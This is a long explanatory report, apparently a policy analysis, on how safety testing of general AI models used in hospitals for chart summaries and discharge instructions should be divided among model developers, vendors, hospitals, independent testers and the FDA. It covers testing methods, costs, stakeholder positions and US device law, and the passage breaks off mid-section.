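# Who Should Be Responsible for Safety Testing When General AI Models Enter Hospitals

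## How a general model becomes a hospital tool, and what testing it can involve

A general model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that a company has trained for many tasks rather than one medical use. Regulators also call it a foundation model. Hospitals use these models to summarise charts, draft replies to patients and answer clinicians' questions about a record, often through software they already owned. The largest supplier is Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, the software that holds patients' charts. Epic's slide deck *Healthcare Intelligence* (McGunigal, 2025) dates its first live customers for generative AI to April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, and counts 374 two years later. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Epic had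 43.7% of the market for acute-care record systems, and more than 300 health care organisations used its AI summaries.

Nobody has settled how to divide the work of testing these tools for safety between the company that trained the model (the model developer), the company that built a product on it (the vendor), the hospital that uses the product (the deployer) and a regulator. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) found no widely adopted procedures for protecting patients when hospitals use clinical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them and none that used generative AI. The generative tools already on the wards therefore got there without that authorisation.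 One lawyer told the same outlet that most of them are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### One tool and its parties

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a community hospital turns on a feature in its record system that summarises a patient's chart and drafts the discharge instructions, the page or two that the patient takes home. The record vendor built the feature, which uses another company's general model to write the text. The hospital has added its own prompt, which gives written directions on what a summary should contain and how the discharge instructions should look.

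The patient is a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. She came in with pneumonia and bled from a stomach ulcer on the third day. A gastroenterologist stopped the blood thinner and wants her to stay off it until a clinic visit two weeks after discharge. If the draft tells her to resume her usual medicines and nobody corrects it, she may bleed again at home.

NYU Langone Health in New York has done something close to this. William Small, the project's lead, explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that Epic handled the integration while the hospital's team wrote the prompt. The team first spent weeks defining a good "hospital course", the account of what happened during a stay, because it found no agreed definition in the literature. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026)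 describes AI chart summaries at all nine of ECU Health's hospitals. Case managers use the summaries in daily discharge rounds.

In the invented hospital, each party sees and controls a different part of the tool.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its own test results | The weights, and when a version appears or retires |
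| Vendor | Its own software and prompts, the model's outputs, whatever the developer chooses to share | Which model to use, which notes go into it, the screen clinicians read, the timing of product updates |
| Hospital | Its patients' records, its own prompt, the drafts, how its staff work | Its own prompt, who gets the tool, the steps around it, whether it runs at all |
| Clinician | The draft and the chart behind it | The wording, up to the moment of signing |
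| Patient | The printed instructions | Nothing in the tool |
| Regulator | What the vendor files, if the product counts as a medical device | The conditions of sale |

A cloud company can also stand between the model's developer and the vendor. In an early announcement, Microsoft described Epic features, including note summarisation, that ran on its Azure OpenAI Service. The vendor may also know little about the model it has bought. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, agency staff warned that device makers may struggle to learn a general model's architecture, training methods or datasets.

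Of the organizations involved, the hospital knows the most about the patients but the least about the model. Its strongest control is to leave features turned off, and some hospitals do this. Diaz (2026), in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*, reported that a health system in Savannah, Georgia, had left 50 features off while it planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight.

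### Six kinds of test

A summary can contain hallucinations, inaccuracies or omissions. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chart assistant that Stanford built for its own hospitals, and separates hallucinations, which have no support in the record, from inaccuracies, which contradict it. Omissions matter as much. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. GPT-4 is long out of date, so those rates are no guide to a 2026 product, but newer products can make the same types of error. For the woman with the ulcer, a hallucination could be an appointment that nobody booked, an inaccuracy could be a wrong restart date, and an omission could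 be leaving out the blood thinner entirely.

**Tests of the model itself** come first. A developer or an outside research group gives the model cases with known answers, often from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The developer may publish the scores in a model card, a short document that explains how the model was trained and tested and where it should not be used. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one such test, which included a discharge note that falsely advised patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted the advice as ordinary guidance.

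Suppose an old note in the woman's chart recommends ibuprofen for her knees. Ibuprofen is dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer, but a model with this weakness may copy the recommendation into her instructions. A hospital might happen to find that error in a single chart and would not know whether the model or the software around it was the cause. Someone testing the model alone can try the same bad advice in hundreds of wordings and knows that any errors come from the model.

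**Tests of the finished product** cover what the vendor has added, especially the software that picks which notes the model receives. Even a flawless model will leave out the blood thinner if it never receives the gastroenterologist's note. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated 706 of Epic's inpatient summaries across a seven-hospital system. On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the available notes, which no test of the model alone would have revealed. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so a small selection could still be a good one.

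In that evaluation, the researchers split the summaries into single facts and ran an automated detector over 40,452 of them. The detector flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. Yesil Science calls these facts fabricated, which overstates the evidence because some flags may be wrong. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of facts in a check of only five summaries. If every disagreement was a false alarm and the same rate held across the whole set, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

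**Local validation** means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients, records and workflow before relying on it. In the example, the hospital's prompt includes an instruction to list all home medicines under the heading "Keep taking". That suits most patients but is wrong for anyone whose doctors have paused a drug. The vendor cannot catch this error because it has never tested that prompt.

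Two early Stanford pilots reported by Shah and colleagues show how much the setting matters. Physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic could use two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries a model drafted for nurses were usable. The pilots were small (the clinic's covered 29 patients), but a gap that wide is hard to explain by chance alone. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from an Epic conference, describes a similar split at Hartford, where inpatient staff were delighted with Epic's chart summary but clinic staff soon stopped using it.

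**Shadow deployment** runs the tool on live cases without showing its output to the clinicians treating them. It catches timing errors that tests on old charts can miss. For example, the tool might write its draft at 5 a.m., when the plan is still to restart the blood thinner at discharge. The gastroenterologist changes the plan at 8 a.m. and files the note at noon, so the draft is out of date. A tester using old charts would give the tool the complete record, including the noon note, and the draft would be right every time.

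Practice on this step varies. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describes silent testing of PEACH, a chatbot for surgical care built on 35 of an institution's own protocols. *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025*, from the University of California, San Francisco, sets out a plan that moves from a comparison on past charts to a prospective pilot. By Lin's account, Hartford went straight from a risk assessment to a pilot. A pilot is not a shadow test if clinicians can act on the model's output. In a ten-week Stanford pilot summarised by epocrates, physicians received drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them.

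**Tests of how clinicians use the output** check whether, for example, a tired resident notices one wrong line in a fluent draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study from NYU Langone, compared drafts by a model and by physicians for 100 admissions. Physicians edited 31.5% of the model's text on average, against 44.8% of the physicians' text, which the team took as a sign of higher quality. But attending physicians who reviewed the edited summaries flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as model drafts, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Physicians may edit a draft less because it is better or because they read it less carefully, and the extra inaccuracies suggest that less careful reading was part of the reason. Small called this automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes.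 NYU Langone then added a link from every fact to the note it came from.

Counting errors in the drafts could not have exposed that problem, because it arises after the draft is written and before it is signed. It bears directly on the usual defence of these tools, which is that a clinician checks everything. Patients are an even weaker check, because they have little chance of spotting errors. The review that describes PEACH also cites an evaluation in which AI made discharge documents easier for patients to read but introduced inaccuracies and omissions.

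**Post-deployment monitoring** is continued measurement once the tool is in use. It is mainly meant to detect drift, a change in performance because the patients, the records or the model has changed. In the fifth month, the vendor moves the feature to a newer model that writes shorter instructions and leaves out the sentence about the blood thinner. The tool had passed every earlier test, but those tests were run on the old model. For tools with a fixed task, Stanford keeps a set of cases with clinicians' answers and reruns it whenever a developer updates or retires a model. Staff also pull some of the same records again from time to time to catch changes in how the hospital documents care.

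Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for testing. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European hospital where 1,028 users adopted a chart assistant over five months, and feedback fell below its level in the pilot. At Stanford, about 5% of users gave any feedback, so Stanford also sampled a tenth of its sessions and had a model compare the summaries with the charts. The comparison gave an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. These counts can't be used to rank the tool against the one above, because the 11.79% is a share of individual facts. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families often notice ordinary safety problems first but usually cannot see that an AI tool was involved.

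### Why general models fit badly into device testing

Device regulation developed around products that do one thing. Software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. Its maker declares an intended use, tests the software on scans that experts have already read, and reports how often it was right. A regulator can check that claim before sale, and a hospital can repeat the test on its own scans. General models are harder to test this way because nearly all of these limits are looser for them. The difference is partly one of degree, since older software could also drift or do worse in a new hospital.

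A general model can receive an unlimited range of inputs. FDA staff wrote in 2024 that evaluating every conceivable input would be unreasonable, and that a small change in phrasing can change the response. Stanford's experience with open-ended questions supports this. Shah and colleagues sorted users' queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched anything in MedHELM, a large set of medical benchmarks that had helped Stanford choose its models. A hospital can narrow the range of inputs by offering only fixed tasks, as in the running example, but every patient's chart is still a new input.

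The outputs also vary. When Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some differences would be appropriate if new notes had arrived between versions. Still, one good draft is weak evidence that the next will be good. Suppose the tool gives the wrong blood-thinner instruction in one draft out of 50. A hospital that reads 30 drafts for such patients has about a 55% chance of seeing no error (0.98 to the power of 30). It would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is a lot of charts for a small hospital with few such patients, and reviewing them would take up many of its physicians' evenings.

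US device law depends on a product's intended use, which is the purpose the vendor declares. The FDA's briefing gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarise a visit but instead produces a diagnosis nobody had raised, which falls outside its declared purpose. A hospital can also take a tool beyond that purpose deliberately. If it adds "suggest any follow-up tests" to the prompt, the summariser starts giving clinical recommendations, perhaps without the vendor knowing. For tools with a broad range of uses, Joyce and colleagues make the hospital's deployment team responsible for defining that range and assessing safety across it. This is sensible in principle, but it is a heavy burden for a hospital with no data scientists.

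Local configuration also increases the number of versions that need testing. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers in August 2026 that they could use one of its 120 AI features unchanged, "shape it" for their organisation, or make their own, Fierce Healthcare reported. If 300 hospitals each write their own prompt for a feature, 300 versions are in use, and the vendor may have tested only one. FDA staff noted in 2024 that site-specific versions make monitoring after sale more complex.

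Updates may be the hardest part, because the hospital depends on the vendor to report them and the vendor depends on the developer. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to flag version changes that may affect safety, which suggests that hospitals cannot take such notice for granted. Vendors cannot be sure of hearing about changes either. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 asked for ideas on how device makers could detect changes in another company's model. Staying on a fixed version helps only until the developer retires it.

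### Four meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for testing can mean performing the test, paying for it, having to disclose the result, or answering for the harm if the test was bad or never happened. A good deal of disagreement about hospital AI arises because people switch between these meanings.

Who can perform a test depends on who has the necessary access. Only the hospital can run the tool silently on its own live patients, and only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. The party that performs a test doesn't have to pay for it, however. When hospital physicians read 150 drafts, the hospital pays for their time, but a contract could make the vendor cover that cost, or a group of hospitals could share it.

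A hospital that tests a tool may not share what it finds. If one hospital learns that the summariser skips pharmacists' notes and tells nobody, hundreds of others must discover the problem themselves, and they will probably miss it. Vendors also publish results selectively. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026) reports Epic's claim that clinicians at several organisations finish discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster with its drafts. A hospital deciding whether to switch the feature on would also want to know how often the drafts are wrong.

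A party can be responsible for harm even if it could not have run the relevant test. According to the FDA's long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, a device maker who builds on such software usually loses control over its development and updates, but must still answer for the device's safety and performance. FDA staff applied this guidance by analogy to general models in 2024. If its summariser counted as a device, the vendor in the example would have to answer for a model whose weights it has never seen.

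Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors have a responsibility to release products that continue to work well, and that in her experience this does not always happen. If a vendor takes this responsibility to mean fixing the faults that a hospital reports, while the hospital takes it to mean that the vendor is monitoring for faults, then nobody is monitoring for them.

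## Arguments over who should do the testing

The FDA asked for public advice on AI devices in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times respondents split largely according to their own interests. The 2025 request, about measuring how devices perform once in use, drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive found that hospitals and medical groups said monitoring was the manufacturers' job, manufacturers said existing rules were enough, and patients asked for stronger reporting. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

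Each of these positions is convenient for the people who hold it. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to put the same questions to all of them. How much does the party know about the system? Can it fix the faults it finds? Does it gain or lose by finding them? Is it independent of the seller? And what would the work cost if that party did it? Roughly, the candidates compare like this:

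| Party | Knowledge | Power to fix | Incentive to find faults | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Best on the model, poor on hospitals | Can retrain the model | Mixed, since medicine is one market among many | None | Low per hospital |
| Vendor | Good on the product, partial on the model | Can change most of the product for every customer | Mixed, since bad results cost sales | None | Low per hospital |
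| Hospital | Best on patients and workflow | Can edit its prompt or turn the tool off | Strong, though weaker once it has paid for the tool | Fair | High, because every hospital repeats the work |
| Independent tester | Whatever the others hand over | None | Strong while buyers are its customers | Good, unless vendors pay it | Low per hospital if many share it |
| Regulator | Whatever the vendor files | Can order changes or removal, but only for devices | Mixed, since it takes the blame for delay as well as harm | Good | Taxes and industry fees |

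### Model developers

A fault in a general model spreads to every product that uses it. If a model accepts dangerous advice from an old note, as several did in Mount Sinai's test, hundreds of chart summarisers and chatbots may share the weakness, and only the developer can retrain the model. The developer can also test before anyone else has access. One good round of testing at that stage would protect every hospital that uses the model, at a trivial cost per patient.

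The developer can't know how its customers will use the model, so its tests would miss a note that the vendor's software skipped, a bad instruction in the hospital's prompt, or a draft written before the plan of care changed. The developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so a good score from its own laboratory is weaker evidence than the same score from another one.

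*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a journal article by Bakul Patel, a senior regulatory director at Google, and David Blumenthal of the Harvard public health school, who propose treating clinical AI much as society treats doctors. A tool would take certification exams, then work under expert supervision as a resident does, and then be retrained and recertified for as long as it stayed in use. The FDA could run the system, or a new public-private national board could grant and withdraw certificates. Patel and Blumenthal argue that nobody can check every possible interaction before a tool is sold, and that a check before sale would miss some of what the tool does later.

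Google sells general models, so it has an interest in this. A certificate that travels with the tool would probably suit a model developer better than a separate device review for each product, and the public-private funding that the article suggests would spread the cost. The analogy with doctors is also weak in places. A doctor is still the same person a month after passing an exam, but a vendor can replace a model overnight, and recertification would deal with this only if it happened at every update. Exams work for doctors partly because a person who can answer hard questions about blood thinners can usually read a chart as well. That link is weaker for models, and the Stanford team found that a large set of medical benchmarks matched only half of its users' twenty most common tasks.

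The US Chamber of Commerce dislikes testing for general competence for a similar reason. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency to test specific tasks under the declared intended use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case needs escalating. It also asked for examples of when shadow deployment would produce good enough evidence for review. The Chamber's members include general-model companies, device makers and health systems, so it represents nearly every side of the argument. Testing by task would probably shift work from the developer to the vendor, because the vendor picks the tasks.

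### Vendors

Hospitals and doctors' groups want the main burden of testing to fall on the companies behind AI tools. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wrote in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that these companies "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity" of what they sell. It argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in systems whose workings they can't see. It wanted standards that would require vendors to measure performance, investigate when a measure crosses a set threshold, and tell users how the tool is performing.

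The association also pointed out that the FDA's adverse event reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between a model's training data and the patients it is now used on. MedTech Dive reported that the American College of Surgeons largely agreed with the association about who should do the monitoring. A year later, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative devices too, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

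The hospitals have a very strong argument that vendors should do the testing because vendors have the power to fix faults. If the summariser skips gastroenterologists' notes, the vendor can correct it for every customer in one release, while a hospital can only complain or work around it. The argument that vendors know the system better is weaker than it sounds. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know how that model works, as MedTech Dive pointed out, and may never have seen the hospital's prompt. The case for vendors is weakest on independence. A vendor that discovers its drafts get blood thinners wrong in one case out of 50 has little reason to publish the figure while its competitors publish nothing.

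Hospitals would still bear some of the cost if vendors did the testing. The hospital association complained in the same letter that vendors often pass the FDA's application fees on to customers through higher prices, and vendors would presumably do the same with the cost of testing. Even so, hospitals would pay less than if each ran its own test, because they would be splitting one bill.

The association's position is awkward because it also asked the FDA to make clear that evaluation standards would not apply to clinical decision support or administrative tools. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from device law, on condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The association argued that these tools often address one problem for a short period, perhaps six months, and that extra requirements would delay them or be impractical. It went further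 in an August letter, the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026). The FDA currently chooses not to enforce device rules against some decision support that offers a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate, and the association asked it to make that policy permanent. In the same letter, the association repeated its request for evaluation standards for the vendors and developers of AI-enabled devices.

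These requests are compatible, because a vendor whose product is exempt from FDA standards could still answer to the hospital under a contract, and the association wanted the agency to spend its effort on higher-risk devices. Oddly, though, the exemption may well cover tools that summarise charts and draft instructions for a clinician to check, which hospitals have already switched on. The vendors of those tools would then have no federal evaluation standard to meet. Hospitals also have an interest beyond getting tools quickly, because some build their own, as Stanford did, and would have to meet any standard set for a tool's maker.

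The exemption also depends heavily on clinicians checking the output. In the NYU Langone results, a model's drafts had more inaccuracies after physicians edited them, which is a reason to doubt that such checking is reliable. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee and an executive at a health care company, told Craven that clinicians are already burnt out, and that expecting them to audit every output is not "realistic or sustainable long term". Showing clinicians a single recommendation might make the problem worse, because they have less to prompt them to reconsider.

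On October 19, 2026, the hospital association sent the agency another set of recommendations, this time on generative AI devices, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

### Hospitals, and the cost of doing everything 5,000 times

If testing has to happen where the errors happen, hospitals are the obvious choice to do it. A hospital can test a model with its own patients, charts, prompts and staff, and testing elsewhere can't replace that. It also has a better incentive than the vendor, because it has no product to sell and its own patients are harmed when the tool fails. It can turn the tool off the same day. However, the executive who championed the purchase may be less willing to hear bad news.

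But hospitals can rarely trace a fault to its source, and they can't repair the model when they do. Many also lack the staff. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some rural and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, may not have enough staff to govern AI tools or keep measuring them, and that many have not deployed any as a result. The association wants someone else to do this work, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but the claim is plausible because a hospital must read many drafts to find a rare error.

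Cost is the strongest objection to having each hospital do all its own testing. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that testing a summariser properly costs 330,000 dollars. Of this, 300,000 pays for tests whose results would be the same at any hospital, such as checking how the model responds to bad advice in hundreds of wordings. The other 30,000 pays for checking the tool against the hospital's own charts and prompt. If 5,000 hospitals each do both parts, they spend 1.65 billion dollars. If somebody does the common part once and each hospital does only its local part, the total is 300,000 dollars plus 5,000 times 30,000, or about 150 million, which saves roughly 1.5 billion dollars in duplicated testing.

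If N hospitals each face a common cost C and a local cost L, testing separately costs N × (C + L), while sharing the common work costs C + N × L. Sharing therefore saves (N − 1) × C, so the saving depends on how much of the work is common to all the hospitals.

The saving may be smaller than it looks, because performance depends on the site. Even within Stanford, early pilots gave very different results in a clinic and on the wards. If half of the supposedly common work has to be repeated at each hospital, the local part rises to 180,000 dollars, the total cost with shared testing rises to about 900 million, and the saving halves to about 750 million. That is still a large saving, but a small hospital that could perhaps have found 30,000 dollars would now need six times as much and may well skip the test.

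Whether a model accepts bad advice depends mostly on the model, so one test can serve everyone who uses the same version. How the vendor's software chooses notes is partly the same across hospitals, but it may also depend on how each hospital labels and files them. The effect of a hospital's own prompt is specific to that hospital. Whether tired doctors overlook errors in fluent text is harder to classify, because doctors are much alike in this respect but their workloads and screens differ. A shared test could cover much of the first two questions but would support only limited conclusions about the others.

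Updates change the costs again. If the vendor switches models four times a year and everybody reruns every test, the common part in the original example costs 1.2 million dollars a year and the local parts cost 600 million. Sharing the common part can save little more at that point, so further savings have to come from making the local test cheaper.

The figure of 1.65 billion also assumes that every hospital would run its own tests, which seems unlikely. If only 500 of the 5,000 did, they would spend 165 million, slightly more than it would cost to share the work and cover all 5,000. Sharing would then save almost no money, and its benefit would be that the other 4,500 hospitals get a tested tool. But if a shared test misses a fault, every hospital misses it, whereas a few hundred separate efforts might have found it (and helped the other hospitals, if anyone had reported it).

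Hospitals and device makers both want the federal government to help pay for adopting AI. The hospital association asked for training, technical help and possibly grants, including for evaluation and monitoring. The device makers' trade association, AdvaMed (2026), asked the health department to consider including hospitals' implementation costs, such as staff training and cybersecurity updates, in Medicare's payment rates.

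### Independent testers

An outside body with no product to defend could do the shared part of the testing once and publish results that let buyers compare tools. Some people have proposed assurance laboratories for this purpose, and these would do well on the criterion where developers and vendors do worst.

AdvaMed opposes such laboratories. According to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*, the group questions whether they would add anything to FDA oversight and warns of redundant regulation, higher costs, and risks to data security and intellectual property. In its February 2026 letter to the health department, AdvaMed argued for consensus standards over "third-party evaluation infrastructures", partly to avoid exposing proprietary methods.

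The worry about redundancy makes sense for AdvaMed's own members, whose products already go through the FDA, but much less sense for a chart summariser. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI, so an outside laboratory that tested these tools would have no federal review to duplicate. The preference for standards also doesn't settle who should do the testing, because a standard only describes how to run a test. If the manufacturer runs it, the standard may improve the test without making it more independent.

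The point about intellectual property is stronger. A tester who sees only the finished product can measure how often it fails but may not learn why. To find out, the tester needs the vendor's prompts, the rules for choosing notes, and perhaps information that the model developer hasn't given even to the vendor. Companies have both legitimate and less legitimate reasons to guard these, and an outside tester without legal powers has to rely on what they agree to share. An outside tester also may not be independent, since a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has some reason to keep them happy.

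### Regulators

Only a government can force a company to hand over test results or stop selling a product, so consumer groups tend to look to the FDA. At the agency's first advisory meeting on generative devices, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) called for thresholds for suspending a device and procedures for promptly taking unsafe ones off the market. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault can protect its own patients but not those at other hospitals.

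The regulator may be poorly placed to take on most of the testing. The FDA generally reviews a manufacturer's evidence instead of running the tests itself, so even a strict regime would leave much of the work with the vendor. The agency also doubts that its usual methods will work for generative devices. In a passage reproduced in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, it wrote that testing a representative sample of their inputs and outputs may not be practical. Its authority here also covers only products that legally count as medical devices, which excludes some of the decision support that hospitals use.

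Medical societies and device makers disagree about whether the FDA needs new rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed thinks the agency's existing powers before and after sale are enough, while the American College of Radiology thinks the FDA's review pathways need updating. Radiologists' views matter here because AI devices are especially common in imaging. AdvaMed, whose members know the FDA's rules and have already paid to comply with them, wants the agency to remain the only federal regulator of devices. It told the health department that parallel requirements elsewhere would add burden without improving safety.

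Despite their public quarrel, the hospital association and AdvaMed would both accept more checks later in exchange for easier entry to the market. The hospital association proposed that vendors who submit detailed monitoring plans should be able to get more uses of a product cleared under fewer applications. AdvaMed suggested that the FDA could authorise some novel devices conditionally, with obligations after sale. This approach may suit general models, whose faults often appear only in use. But somebody would have to enforce the later checks, because a hospital that has built its discharge rounds around a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

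Nearly everyone who wrote to the FDA seems to want "risk-based" oversight. The American Medical Association called for it in October 2026. So did the hospital association, AdvaMed and, in a letter about generative AI, CTA, the consumer technology industry's trade group, which also warned against burdensome mandates while admitting that few established protocols settle who should monitor these tools after deployment. The agreement gets thinner once the parties say what they consider low risk:

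- The hospital association puts clinical decision support there, which hospitals use and sometimes build.
- The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA in 2025 that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after sale. Many of its members' products presumably fit that description.
- The Chamber of Commerce objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it directly, a growing market for its technology members.

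Most general models are locked, meaning that their weights stay the same until a new version is released, however many charts they read. The hospital association's letters describe AI tools as continually taking in data and updating themselves, which is misleading for most of these products. A summariser that uses a locked model can still produce different output if the hospital changes its note templates or the vendor replaces the model with another locked one. This is how the woman's instructions lost their warning about the blood thinner in the fifth month, without any model learning by itself. By the manufacturers' logic, such a summariser might need no monitoring. A rule that covered only models that change autonomously would miss this kind of failure.

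AdvaMed draws a more useful distinction, between simple and advanced AI devices. It complained to the health department that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance treated all AI devices alike, and that the recommendations for monitoring would burden simple products for little clinical benefit. But it accepted that advanced systems such as deep neural networks "may warrant targeted regulatory attention". General models are deep neural networks, so even the device makers' main lobby has left open the possibility of closer oversight for them.

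### What clinicians and patients say

Surveys of clinicians mostly cover blame rather than who should run the tests. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Care* (Hantel et al., 2024) reports a survey of 387 US oncologists, of whom 204 replied. Among respondents, who could name more than one party, 90.7% held AI developers responsible for medico-legal problems arising from the use of AI, 47.1% held physicians responsible and 43.1% held hospitals responsible.

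Oncologists have an obvious interest in who gets blamed, and these results can't show that developers would be good at testing. The survey ran from late 2022 to mid-2023, when hardly any hospitals had generative tools, and "developers" could mean both the company that trains a model and the one that sells the product. In two other answers that bear more directly on testing, 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI tools, but only 27.9% felt confident that they could judge how representative a model's data were. The same is broadly true of other clinicians, who are willing to take on the duty but lack the information to carry it out.

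Patients have asked mainly for disclosure. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI played a part in their care decisions or communications, MedTech Dive reported. That result doesn't show who patients think should do the testing, and survey respondents rarely turn down information. But Cordovano also complained that patients "have no idea" where AI enters their care, which matters for testing because people can't report a tool's mistakes if they don't know it exists. The advisory committee agreed that telling patients and providers about the use of AI may be important.

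Patients also want testers to count different things. Andrea Downing, president of the Light Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns for patients' rights in health technology, told the FDA in 2025 that people experience a misfiring device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed, and asked for evaluations to include these. Suppose the woman with the ulcer reads that she should resume her usual medicines, remembers that the gastroenterologist told her the opposite, and spends two days trying to reach the clinic before taking anything. She isn't physically harmed, so nobody files an injury report. A physician auditing the draft would record one inaccuracy, but would have to ask her to learn about the two days.

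Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, asked the agency for notice when a model changes. Hospitals want the same notice, and they and the vendors would receive it before patients.

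## What United States law requires of each party

Federal law doesn't entitle patients to be told that a hospital's AI model has changed. Whether the hospital must be told, and whether anyone had to test the tool before selling it, depends mostly on whether the tool is legally a medical device. Many of the generative tools already used on hospital wards probably don't meet that definition.

### How a tool becomes a medical device

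The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act begins with a broad definition of a device, which covers any product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Because the definition depends on intention, the same general model can fall outside device law when a company sells it for writing emails and under it when a vendor builds it into a product for choosing drugs. Device law places no duty on a developer that sells its model for general use, because that developer has declared no medical purpose.

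In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: software for running a health care facility, for general wellness, for keeping patient records, for storing and displaying results, and for some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, deals with the facility exclusion, which would cover a tool that only books clinic visits. According to Winston & Strawn's *FDA Conforms Regulations to Exclude Certain Software Functions*, the records exclusion covers records only to the extent that they do the job of a paper chart. A summariser does more than that because it selects and rewrites notes, so its vendor would be safer relying on the exclusion for decision support.

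That exclusion has four conditions, and a product must meet all of them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, the raw signal from a laboratory instrument, or patterns such as a heart tracing. It may read a radiologist's written report.
2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations.
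4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

The vendor applies these conditions to its own product and doesn't have to file its reasoning with anyone.

The fourth condition is the difficult one for general models. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that interprets the exclusion, recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. A vendor that rents another company's model may not know much of this. The guidance also recommends that the output flag missing information. But these are only recommendations, and the agency accepts other ways of letting a clinician check the basis for the output. The links that NYU Langone added from each fact to its source note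 are probably a good one. They help a physician check what a draft contains, although they can't show that the draft has left out the blood thinner.

The condition also concerns what the vendor intends clinicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA argues in the guidance that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, which is why software for urgent decisions fails the condition. But the NYU Langone physicians who left more inaccuracies in model-written drafts were editing summaries of hospital stays, which is not emergency work. The agency comes closest to asking for a test of this when it remarks that some developers may need to study usability.

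### One recommendation instead of a list

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one answer instead of a list of options. Critics objected that developers would have to offer a list even when only one option made sense. On January 6, 2026, the agency relaxed the policy in revised guidance without first asking for public comment, and on January 29 it replaced that guidance with another version.

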